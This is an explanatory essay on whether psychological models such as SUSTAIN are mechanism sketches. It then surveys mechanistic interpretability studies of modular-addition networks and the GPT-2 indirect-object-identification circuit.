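A capacity can be divided into steps in many ways that all yield the same behaviour. ALCOVE and SUSTAIN, for example, both match a good deal of data on how people categorise. Piccinini and Craver argue that if the steps have no connection to components, nothing distinguishes the system's actual causal structure from a merely possible one or from "arbitrary partitions of the system's capacities". A psychologist who claims that people really do form clusters is therefore already making a claim about components, without describing them. Piccinini and Craver conclude that psychologists ought to let knowledge of the brain constrain their models.

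This is a good argument against treating a fit to behaviour as sufficient. But it shows only that something in the brain must carry out the steps of a true model, not that the model remains incomplete until someone identifies it. *Psychology and Neuroscience* (2022) points out a related weakness. Piccinini and Craver's key premise, that functional analyses are sketches, is descriptive, but their reasons for it concern what functional analyses should be. Even if psychologists are wrong to ignore the brain, their explanations might not be sketches of it.

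### Why the models might be complete as they stand

In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, published in the same issue of *Synthese*, Weiskopf applies the mechanists' own standards to ALCOVE and SUSTAIN. A good explanation should let people say what would have happened under other conditions and, at least in principle, control the phenomenon. Both models allow this. A researcher can change the attentional gates in the program and see which mistakes follow, and can change a person's attention by rewarding correct answers or adding distractions.

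Craver also lists four tests for whether a part is real. It should have stable properties, independent methods should detect it, researchers should be able to manipulate it, and it should exist under normal conditions. Weiskopf argues that attentional gates pass all four. Attention reliably makes some differences between items count for more, it shows up in judgements of similarity as well as in sorting, experimenters can manipulate it, and it operates in normal thinking. If he is right, these models describe causes and are more than phenomenal models.

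Weiskopf next claims that a model's components need not match separate parts of the brain. In the program, the gate is a particular place where attention affects sorting, but the brain may have no such place. The items that ALCOVE stores one by one might be spread over large portions of the cortex. Weiskopf compares this to economics, where one can explain how a central bank influences lending without asking where the market is. His later reply to Piccinini and Craver, *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, adds that a model can have gaps that don't need neuroscience to fill them. Researchers can add detail at the same level or go down a level and explain how the components work.

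Alan Baddeley's model of working memory shows how far the first kind of detail can go. People find "man, cat, map, cab, can" harder to recall in order than words that sound different, while similarity of meaning makes no difference. This suggests that the short-term store holds sounds. The effect disappears when people keep repeating another word aloud while reading the list, apparently because they can no longer convert the written words into inner speech. Psychologists thus replaced a filler term, "store", with something more specific without examining a brain.

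Weiskopf regards how neurons do all this as a separate question. Machamer and colleagues accept that every field's explanations bottom out somewhere, and if an explanation were incomplete until someone had explained its components too, most of neuroscience would consist of sketches. This is his best argument, because mechanists cannot easily reject it without giving up the idea of bottoming out. He concedes that most current psychological models are sketchy and that some may turn out to be sketches of neural mechanisms, but he denies that they all must be.

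Povich (2015), in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, sides with Piccinini and Craver. He thinks widely distributed parts are harder to find but no less real. Weiskopf objects that if such parts count, the word "mechanism" no longer means much. Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, replies that it still excludes mere aggregates. A mechanism's behaviour depends on how its parts are organised, whereas a fluid's concentration stays the same when its particles are rearranged. This answers the objection but weakens the thesis. If a part can be any set of structural properties that researchers can reliably detect, then calling SUSTAIN a mechanism sketch means little more than that some organised process in the brain does what the model describes, and Weiskopf could accept most of that.

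Weiskopf and Povich also disagree about components that nothing in the brain could match. JIM, a model of how people recognise objects, marks which features belong to the same object by making the corresponding units fire together, through links that carry signals infinitely fast. Weiskopf calls these links a useful fiction, which the model's makers do not clearly intend to replace. Povich treats them as a black box for whatever binds features together in the brain, and thinks the links themselves explain nothing. He points out that they raised a question for physiologists, whether real neurons can synchronise without also exciting or inhibiting one another. That seems right, but it shows that the links were useful for research, which Weiskopf does not deny.

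### Two kinds of filter

Stinson (2013), in *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models*, compares two histories to check whether psychologists develop their models by filling them in, as one might expect if the models are sketches. Physiologists did fill in their account of sodium channel gating, replacing a vaguely drawn gate with specific proposals and then with the structure of a protein. The psychologists' example, a model of attention, also has a "filter" and a "channel", but it developed differently.

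Donald Broadbent proposed the attention filter in 1958 to explain how people who hear a different message in each ear can follow one and ignore the other. In his model, both messages enter a short-term store, and the filter lets one through to a channel with limited capacity. People notice some things in the message they are ignoring, such as their own name, so in 1960 Anne Treisman changed the filter to weaken the ignored message instead of blocking it. In 1977 Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider added a second route to separate deliberate attention from automatic processing. They and Treisman made these changes in response to new results about behaviour, without proposing what the filter might be made of. Stinson concludes that psychologists refine the kind of model they started with, and that such models do not specify a mechanism's entities and activities, even sketchily.

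The history is weaker evidence than it looks. Broadbent wrote that physiologists could attach their knowledge to his description "when the latter becomes available", which roughly fits Piccinini and Craver's view. For decades there were few ways to study a working human brain, so psychologists may have had no choice but to leave the filter's neural mechanism unspecified. By 2003 Schneider and Jason Chein were mapping the boxes of a later version onto brain regions. The comparison does support Weiskopf on one point, that psychologists can improve a model for a long time without explaining how the brain implements it.

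Memory is a harder case for Piccinini and Craver, because here researchers did have evidence from the brain. Psychologists divide memory into encoding, storage and retrieval. After surgeons removed much of the hippocampus from a patient known as H.M., he could form few new memories, so researchers searched the hippocampus for parts that perform each operation, with little success. Recordings from rats instead revealed hippocampal cells that fire when the animal is in a particular place. Later studies cast doubt on whether encoding and retrieval are separate operations in the brain.

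Piccinini and Craver say that if brain research forces such changes, the functional analysis of memory "will have to change". But psychologists still use it to design experiments, and clinical researchers use it to work out how to help patients remember what they learned in therapy. It still gives useful answers to the questions psychologists ask with it. It is a poor guide to the hippocampus, but that is a flaw only if the analysis is meant as a sketch of the hippocampus.

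### Beetles in a scanner

For SUSTAIN and ALCOVE, Povich cites a 2012 imaging study by Tyler Davis, Bradley Love (one of SUSTAIN's makers) and Alison Preston. Participants in a scanner saw drawings of eight beetles, one at a time. They judged whether each beetle lived in hole A or hole B and then learned whether they were right. The beetles differed in four of five attributes (eyes, tail, legs, antennae and fangs). A single attribute was enough to sort six of the eight. For example, three of the four beetles from hole A might have thick legs, and three of the four from hole B thin ones. The other two beetles were exceptions, which had the legs typical of the other hole.

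SUSTAIN predicts that people will recognise these exceptions more strongly than items that follow the rule. In the animal example, it gives the bat its own cluster, which a second bat matches exactly, whereas an ostrich is still 0.9 away from the bird cluster it shares with the robin. ALCOVE predicts no advantage for exceptions because it stores every item separately. Both models predict that exceptions cause larger errors and that errors shrink with learning.

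Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity by a few seconds. In model-based fMRI, researchers run the model through the same trials as the participant and record one of its internal quantities, such as recognition strength, on each trial. They then adjust these values for the blood's delayed response and look for brain regions where the fMRI signal rises and falls with the adjusted values.

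Davis and colleagues found that SUSTAIN's recognition strength and error both correlated with activity in the medial temporal lobe, including the hippocampus on both sides, the parahippocampal cortex and the perirhinal cortex. ALCOVE's error also correlated with activity there, but its recognition strength did not. Povich concludes that the evidence favors SUSTAIN as a description of the actual mechanism. He also thinks the study shows that Davis and colleagues treat the models as sketches, because they say they are testing a "proposed mapping" between SUSTAIN and the medial temporal lobe.

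The result supports SUSTAIN, but only through recognition strength, since error does not separate the models. It also concerns only one part of the brain, and a nonsignificant correlation there does not show that people store no individual items elsewhere. In 2020 Caitlin Bowman, Takako Iwashita and Dagmar Zeithamova reported signs of both kinds of memory in a single task. During learning, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus followed a model that stores category averages, while activity in parts of the lateral frontal and parietal cortex followed one that stores individual items. It may therefore be too simple to ask which model is right.

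Povich's own definitions suggest that a correlation like this does not fill a gap in the mechanism. He writes that researchers make a how-possibly model more how-actually by testing it, without changing the model, whereas they complete a sketch by adding the missing details. Davis and colleagues tested SUSTAIN without changing it. Their results strengthened the support for the model and gave two of its quantities a rough location. But a region such as the hippocampus contains millions of cells, and the study does not show how they form a cluster, store it or compare it with a new beetle. In Darden's terms, the cluster is still a grey box, though researchers now have a better idea of where to look for the mechanism behind it.

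Knowing where to look is still useful because, as Povich points out, it raises questions that SUSTAIN alone could not answer, such as how damage to the hippocampus would affect categorisation. In 2007, Love and Todd Gureckis had proposed that the hippocampus forms new clusters, the perirhinal cortex detects familiar items and the prefrontal cortex directs the storage and retrieval of clusters. Also in 2020, Michael Mack, Preston and Love linked activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to how selectively people attend to relevant features, as estimated with a learning model. Such studies link more of the model's quantities to brain regions, but they are correlational. Weiskopf can accept all of them because he allows evidence from any source to support a psychological model without making that model a description of the brain.

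### What would decide the question

Whether a model is a sketch depends partly on what it is supposed to explain. SUSTAIN explains why people recognise exceptions better than ordinary items by giving exceptions their own clusters, but it is only a sketch of how a brain learns exceptions. *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* traces the dispute to a similar question, whether what makes something a task, such as sorting beetles, is independent of the mechanism that performs it. If it is independent, analysing the task is a different kind of explanation from describing the mechanism. If tasks depend on mechanisms, Piccinini and Craver have a stronger case.

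When researchers offer a model as a sketch of the brain, interventions would test it better than correlations. If the hippocampus forms SUSTAIN's new clusters, then disrupting it during learning should make exceptions much harder to learn but leave people able to learn the rule. Disrupting the regions that direct attention should produce a different set of mistakes, which researchers can predict by altering the model's attentional gates. If such results held up, physiologists could study how cells in each region do the work, and each finding would fill in a component already in the model. If no region or network had these separate effects but SUSTAIN still predicted how people learn in new situations, Weiskopf would be right that its clusters correctly describe how people learn without corresponding to separate parts of the brain.

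## Modular addition: filling a black box in a small network

It is hard to settle whether SUSTAIN's clusters correspond to anything in the brain, partly because neuroscientists cannot record every cell in the hippocampus while someone learns to sort beetles. With a small artificial network, researchers can read every connection strength and, if the task is small enough, run every possible input. Networks that do modular addition have become a standard test case for this kind of study. Yet for nearly two years, the published explanations described one layer only by its inputs and outputs.

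### A task with 12,769 questions

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock face with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The sum of 50 and 80 is 130, which is 17 past a full turn, so the answer is 17. Each of the two numbers can take 113 values, so there are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs to add.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a single-layer transformer with four attention heads, an MLP layer of 512 units and roughly 226,000 connection strengths in total. Its input is two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and it outputs a score for each possible answer from 0 to 112. The team trained it on a random 30 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

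The task has a known right answer for every input, so it is clear what the network does when it succeeds. Information can bypass the MLP layer, but removing the bypass did not change accuracy. The output scores are therefore close to a fixed matrix multiplied by the activity of the layer's 512 units, which leaves few places to search for the mechanism.

The network soon answered all its training questions correctly but still failed most of the test questions, so it had apparently memorised the training answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test questions jumped to nearly 100 per cent. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed jump in 2022 and named it grokking. The jump was puzzling because the network's training accuracy was already perfect.

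### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. For a frequency k, it represents a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. It then combines the two inputs according to the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the correct answer.

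The network they studied most closely uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a turn. The number 50 therefore lies at 700/113 turns, which leaves 22/113 of a turn, or about 70.1°. The number 80 lies at 103/113 of a turn, or about 328.1°. Their cosines and sines are

a = 50: cosine 0.341, sine 0.940

b = 80: cosine 0.849, sine −0.528

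The first identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 ≈ 0.79, and the second gives 0.940 × 0.849 − 0.341 × 0.528 ≈ 0.62. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is 12/113 of a turn. The number 17 lies at the same angle, since 14 × 17 = 238 leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 113, so its score is cos 0° = 1.

One frequency is not enough in practice, because 9 and 25 lie only 1/113 of a turn away from 17 and score 0.998. Other frequencies separate them. At frequency 35, for example, 9 and 25 lie almost opposite 17 and score −0.99. All five waves peak together only at the correct answer, so if they had equal weight, 17 would total 5 and the other two about 1.4 each.

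### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the connection strengths. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits any pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the matrix that turns numbers into vectors. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a significant size, and later parts of the network used five of these. The matrix leading from the MLP units to the scores was even simpler. A cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, ten patterns in all, reproduced it with a residual of less than 0.55 per cent of its size.

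They next checked the MLP units' output along those ten directions. If the network uses the identities, the output along each direction should follow cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), and these functions accounted for between 93 and 98 per cent of its variance. For frequency 14, the two largest terms in the cosine direction were 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) and −43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb), close to the equal and opposite weights that the identity requires. A weighted sum of five cosines also explained 95 per cent of the variance in the final scores.

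The ablations tested whether the network depends on these patterns. The team measured its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The intact network's loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing all frequencies except these five lowered it by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions from the MLP layer's output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.7 expected from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

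The improvements matter less than they may seem to, because every loss is close to zero, but they do suggest that whatever the waves leave out isn't helping the network. Together with the result for the ten directions, this is good evidence that the description is faithful for the parts of the mechanism it covers.

The explanation also made grokking easier to understand. The team went back through the training and measured how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training questions without them. For the first 1,400 passes it relied on memorisation. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes the wave mechanism formed gradually, although test accuracy barely moved. Weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks connection strengths during training, then removed most of what the network had memorised, and test accuracy jumped. *Explaining grokking through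 circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly divides the network into a generalising and a memorising circuit, and hypothesises that no others matter much for the loss.

This works only in retrospect, because researchers must know which frequencies the finished network uses before they can track them. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when the jump would occur.

### The multiplication nobody had derived

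The identities require the network to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb), but its MLP units cannot multiply two inputs. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Attention heads can multiply to some extent, because they scale information from one position by a weight that depends on other positions. Two of the four heads produced approximate products of waves, but this did not explain what the 512 MLP units contribute.

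Nanda and colleagues fitted curves to the units' activity. For 433 of the 512 units, a formula containing products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. Replacing these units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent. The formulas describe the units' outputs well, but the team fitted them to the results of running the network rather than deriving them from the connection strengths, so the fit could not explain why sums passed through ReLU look like products.

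The layer was a black box in the broad sense of the term. The paper's outline of the algorithm says only that the network computes the identities "in the attention and MLP layers", where "compute" is a filler term. Nothing marked this gap, and the abstract says the team "fully" reverse-engineered the algorithm. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls it "completely understandable". Both statements are defensible if they refer to the algorithm and not to how the network carries it out, but a reader could easily miss the difference.

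### The clock and the pizza

Later in 2023, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave evidence that the algorithm itself might vary. The researchers trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention. In others, they fixed the attention so that the network always gave a and b equal weight and could not multiply them there. Both kinds learned the task perfectly and usually placed the numbers on circles. The researchers gave the name "clock" to the procedure Nanda's group had described, and argued that the networks with fixed attention use another, which they called the "pizza".

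A pizza network averages the two vectors instead of adding their angles. In the example above, the point halfway between 50 and 80 is

((0.341 + 0.849)/2, (0.940 − 0.528)/2) ≈ (0.595, 0.206)

This point lies inside the circle, at an angle of 19.1°, which is half of 38.2°. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find out which line the point is on. It does this by doubling the angle. Doubling also takes care of midpoints on the opposite side of the centre, because an extra half turn becomes a full one. The scores are then

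|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor, which the clock's scores lack, is the midpoint's distance from the centre, here about 0.63. If a and b lie opposite each other, their midpoint is at the centre and has no direction, so the method fails for that pair at that frequency.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the procedures apart. In the fixed-attention network they examined most closely, the correct answer's score depended strongly on a − b. When they kept only one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. They also compared how the scores respond to small changes in each input. A change in either input has the same effect if the network averages them first, but if it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other. On a scale where 100 per cent means identical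 effects, the fixed-attention network scored 99.4 per cent and the ordinary one 33.4 per cent.

As the strength of attention increased, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task met a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles, and the team left the others largely unexplained. An explanation of one trained network is therefore weak evidence about how another works, even if the two give identical answers.

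### Adding up rectangles

In the pizza networks, the missing step was narrower and easier to state, since the MLP layer has to double an angle. Zhong and colleagues had shown how a few absolute values could roughly do this, but their main evidence that the trained layer does it came from running the layer on every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the trained layer doubles the angle. Lawrence Chan worked on both this paper and the one from Nanda's group.

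They described each of the 512 units by its frequency and its phase, the amount by which its wave is shifted. Ignoring a factor that is the same for all units of one frequency, a unit with phase φ outputs

ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)]

Its connection to each answer c is also a wave, cos(wc + 2φ). In the connection strengths, the phase of this second wave was almost exactly twice that of the first, and the phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the units' contributions is then like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per unit. With infinitely many units the sum would become an integral:

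∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs over a full circle. The right-hand side is the score the network needs.

The integral works because ReLU cuts off the lower half of a wave, and the remaining bumps are themselves a sum of waves:

ReLU(cos x) = 1/π + ½ cos x + (2/3π) cos 2x − …

The third term has twice the original frequency. Since each unit's connection to c uses twice the unit's phase, the third term's contributions reinforce one another when summed over the units, while those of the other terms cancel. Nothing in the layer multiplies a by b. The doubling comes from the ReLU and a relation between phases that researchers can check in the connection strengths, so this explanation provides the derivation that curve fitting could not provide.

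The researchers also resolved an oddity. For the pizza network as a whole, the clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in the scores and the pizza formula only 86 per cent. Each unit turned out to carry a weaker second wave, usually at twice its main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

This term is largest when a and b lie opposite each other, making w(a − b) half a turn, and the pizza procedure fails in this case. Zhong and colleagues had found extra circles with the same formula but thought they did not significantly affect the final predictions. The two findings are compatible because accuracy depends only on which score is highest, and the extra circles can change the scores considerably without changing which is highest.

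The explanation does not cover every network. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every unit had the same main frequency in its input and output. In 78 of those 100, the phases followed the doubling rule closely at all the main frequencies. All 151 networks had fixed attention, so the paper did not show how the MLP layer works in the network that Nanda's group studied.

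### Proof length as a measure of what is missing

Craver's scale of completeness has no units, but *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to measure how much of a neural network's mechanism an explanation has captured. Suppose someone wants to prove that a network is right at least a certain percentage of the time. Running the network on every input proves the exact figure and requires no understanding of the mechanism, but it takes a great deal of computation. Proving that accuracy is at least 0 per cent takes no computation, because this is true of any network. Someone who understands the mechanism should be able to write a proof that is much shorter than checking every input and still guarantees a high accuracy.

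They tried this on a simpler task than modular addition, picking the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They used 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. If the mechanism picks the largest number over each smaller number separately, it will also pick it when several smaller numbers appear together. A proof therefore doesn't have to check most of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

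| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Separate the network's three pathways | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the explanation of each pathway | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column gives an estimate of how many numbers someone would still have to measure after accepting the explanation. The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes sixteen times less computation than the second but guarantees much less. A proof must allow for the worst case in anything the explanation doesn't cover, much like an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the most harmful values possible. An explanation that omits something the network relies on therefore produces a weak guarantee. Among proofs of the same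 type, guarantees tended to be better for networks that the explanation fitted more closely.

Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to the MLP layer. They ran every input and found that the layer's output differs from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent. They could also prove an upper limit on this error without running every input, in a number of steps proportional to the size of the layer. That limit was much looser, at 48 to 70 per cent, but any limit below 100 per cent shows that the integral captures something real. The gap between the measured error and the proven limit reflects what they could not explain efficiently, mainly how errors from unevenly spaced rectangles cancel.

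*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, whereas ablation does not penalise an explanation for being almost as complicated as the network. But a guarantee can be weak either because researchers have missed part of the mechanism or because they understand it but lack a short argument that small errors will cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short argument exists, because such errors may have no structure. Proof length is therefore better at confirming that an explanation is good than at showing that one is incomplete.

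### One algorithm or several

*A Toy Model of Universality* made an early attempt at a general account of such networks by extending the rotation idea from modular addition to other mathematical groups, including permutations, the ways of rearranging a list. But in 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and instead found a mechanism based on sorting the elements into subsets called cosets.

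McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs all follow one abstract procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates instead of giving an exact remainder. At frequency 14, the candidates near 17 are 9, 25, 1, 33 and so on, in steps of 8. Several frequencies together leave only one number. They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and trained networks followed this pattern over a wide range of moduli.

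This is a mechanism schema, and they compare it to a search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. At this level, the clock and the pizza could both be correct descriptions of how particular networks carry out the procedure. But McCracken and colleagues found that units in the first MLP layer almost always receive a plain sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, even in clock networks. Nanda's group had fitted products instead, though some of this disagreement may arise because they fitted the units' outputs, after ReLU, while McCracken's group fitted the inputs.

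At the end of the year, several of the same researchers published *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded a clock and a pizza network that Zhong's group had published and plotted the inputs to all the MLP units of one frequency. If the clock network had already added the angles, the points should have formed a circle, but in both networks they formed a filled disc, as averaging would produce. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and the team concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, the integral found by Yip's group might also explain much of how networks with ordinary attention work, although nobody has yet shown this.

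The evidence for a shared mechanism is good for networks like the ones they trained, but their conclusion is too broad. They added modulo 59 and trained on 90 per cent of the pairs, whereas Nanda's group used modulo 113, 30 per cent of the pairs and much stronger weight decay. Zhong's group had found that small changes in the set-up can change the procedure a network learns. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a possible exception. It reports grokking in an image-generating network that receives the numbers as pictures, and finds the trigonometric identities in the MLP layer's inputs, before its nonlinear step. This suggests that attention had already done the multiplying, as in the clock.

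Other researchers have begun to use the wave mechanism to design networks. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) restricts a transformer so that it has less freedom to memorise answers in forms other than waves. The aim is to skip the long delay before the network generalises. The experiments cover multiplication modulo 113 as well as addition, because multiplication of the nonzero numbers has the same circular structure, with 112 positions instead of 113.

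## Indirect object identification: a circuit revised part by part

The networks that add modulo 113 have a single layer, and a formula gives the right answer to every question. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers of twelve attention heads each and learned from web text. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this prediction to 26 attention heads and listed what they could not explain about those heads. Other researchers have since filled some of those gaps and found that the usual score for a circuit does not reliably show how much of the circuit is missing.

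### The task

Mary is the indirect object of "gave" and John is its subject. The team generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, the network's score for the right name minus its score for the subject's name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John" (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The right name scored higher in 99.3 per cent of the sentences.

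A network can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. To find the heads that carry out this procedure, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching limited to chosen routes through the network. They ran the network on a normal sentence but replaced one head's direct input to the output with that head's activity on a version of the sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, the head was helping to produce the answer. They then worked back towards the input, looking for earlier heads that influence the ones they had found.

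### The circuit on one sentence

The 26 heads fall into seven classes, including three heads that fit their class only loosely.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" |
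| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | varies |

The duplicate token heads detect the repetition directly, by attending from the second "John" to the first. The induction heads detect it indirectly. The previous token heads have already recorded at "went" that the preceding word was "John". When "John" occurs again, the induction heads match it to this record and attend to "went". Both routes leave information at the second "John" about where the first one was.

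The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move this information to the last word, "to". There it causes the name movers to mostly ignore both occurrences of "John" and attend to "Mary", whose score they raise. The name movers seem to copy names in general. When the team calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name, that name was among its top five words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

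The negative name movers also attend to "Mary", but they lower its score. The backup name movers normally contribute little, but they contribute more when someone removes the name movers.

The circuit contains no MLP layers because the team left all of them running and did not study them. The network could still do the task when any one MLP layer after the first was removed, but not when all of them were. The MLP layers are therefore a black box that the circuit relies on.

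### Three tests of a circuit

To run a circuit C on its own, Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three unrelated names. This mean ablation removes information that varies between sentences, such as which name occurs twice, but keeps information that doesn't, such as the fact that a name should come next. F(C) is the average logit difference of the circuit, and F(M) is that of the whole network M.

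Faithfulness requires that the circuit perform about as well as the network, so that this difference is small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The 26 heads recover 87 per cent of the network's logit difference, falling short of the full 3.56 by 0.46.

Circuit completeness requires that the two still agree after researchers remove the same components from both. For every set K of the circuit's components, this difference should be small:

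|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

Suppose a network contains two separate circuits that can each do the task alone, so either one is faithful. If researchers have found only one and remove all its components from both the circuit and the full network, the circuit has nothing left, but the network still answers correctly.

Minimality requires that every component v make a difference in some situation. For each v there should be a set K for which this difference is large:

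|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

The set K is needed because a head that has a backup may look useless until the backup is gone.

Every component passed the minimality test, although some had an effect of only about 1 per cent of the network's logit difference. Completeness was harder to test, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The circuit and the network agreed well when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when the team searched step by step for the sets that made the two disagree most, it found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the network's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what the sets had in common.

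They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. It was slightly more faithful than the full circuit, with a difference of only 0.1, but removing random sets of heads showed that it was incomplete. In the search for the worst sets, both circuits did about equally badly, so the evidence that the full 26-head circuit is more complete comes only from the easier tests.

Wang and colleagues presented their account as unfinished. They did not know what the S-inhibition heads' signals consist of or what the MLP layers do, and they could only guess why the negative and backup heads exist. Negative heads might make the network's predictions less confident, which would reduce the penalty for its mistakes in training. Backup heads might come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

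### Why some heads lower the right answer

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained what the negative heads do by studying one of them on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred in the text, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero) attends back to that word and lowers its score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers the score of "love", which helps the network predict "war".

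In the sentence about the store, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so head 10.7 lowers its score too, though not enough to change the prediction. The head lowers the right answer's score only because copying an earlier word happens to be correct in this task. This would have been hard to discover from the task's sentences alone, since the word the head suppresses is the correct one in nearly all of them.

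The evidence comes from the head's connection strengths as well as from its behaviour. For 84.7 per cent of the words and word pieces in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to one puts it among the ten whose scores the head lowers most. The team then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the network's predictions moved, compared with removing the head's direct effect altogether:

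share explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head removed)

D is the average KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The share was 76.9 per cent. The team did not explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

The guess about hedging may be partly right. Removing the head's direct effect turned the network from overconfident to underconfident. But McDougall and colleagues point out that this could be a side effect of suppressing careless copying, and they leave open why training produces such heads.

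Other heads in the circuit also seem to have uses beyond this task. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found much the same circuit in GPT-2 medium, a larger model. The model used most of the same heads to name the colour of an object in a list. It was much less accurate at this colour task, but making a few middle-layer heads act more as they do in the name task greatly improved its accuracy. For that to work, the researchers' description of those heads had to be roughly right.

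### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Researchers now call this compensation self-repair. Dropout cannot fully explain it, because in 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a larger language model trained without dropout.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair each later head provides. If a head contributes x to the logit difference normally and y after the name movers are removed, its share is y − x divided by the sum of these changes over all later heads. The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the repair. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly before these heads act, so they suppress it less.

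The backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, and more when the name movers are removed. Researchers don't know what the backup heads are responding to. The obvious candidate is the pattern of activity that stands for "Mary" in the name movers' output, but when the team stripped this pattern from the changes reaching the backup heads, most of them behaved much as before.

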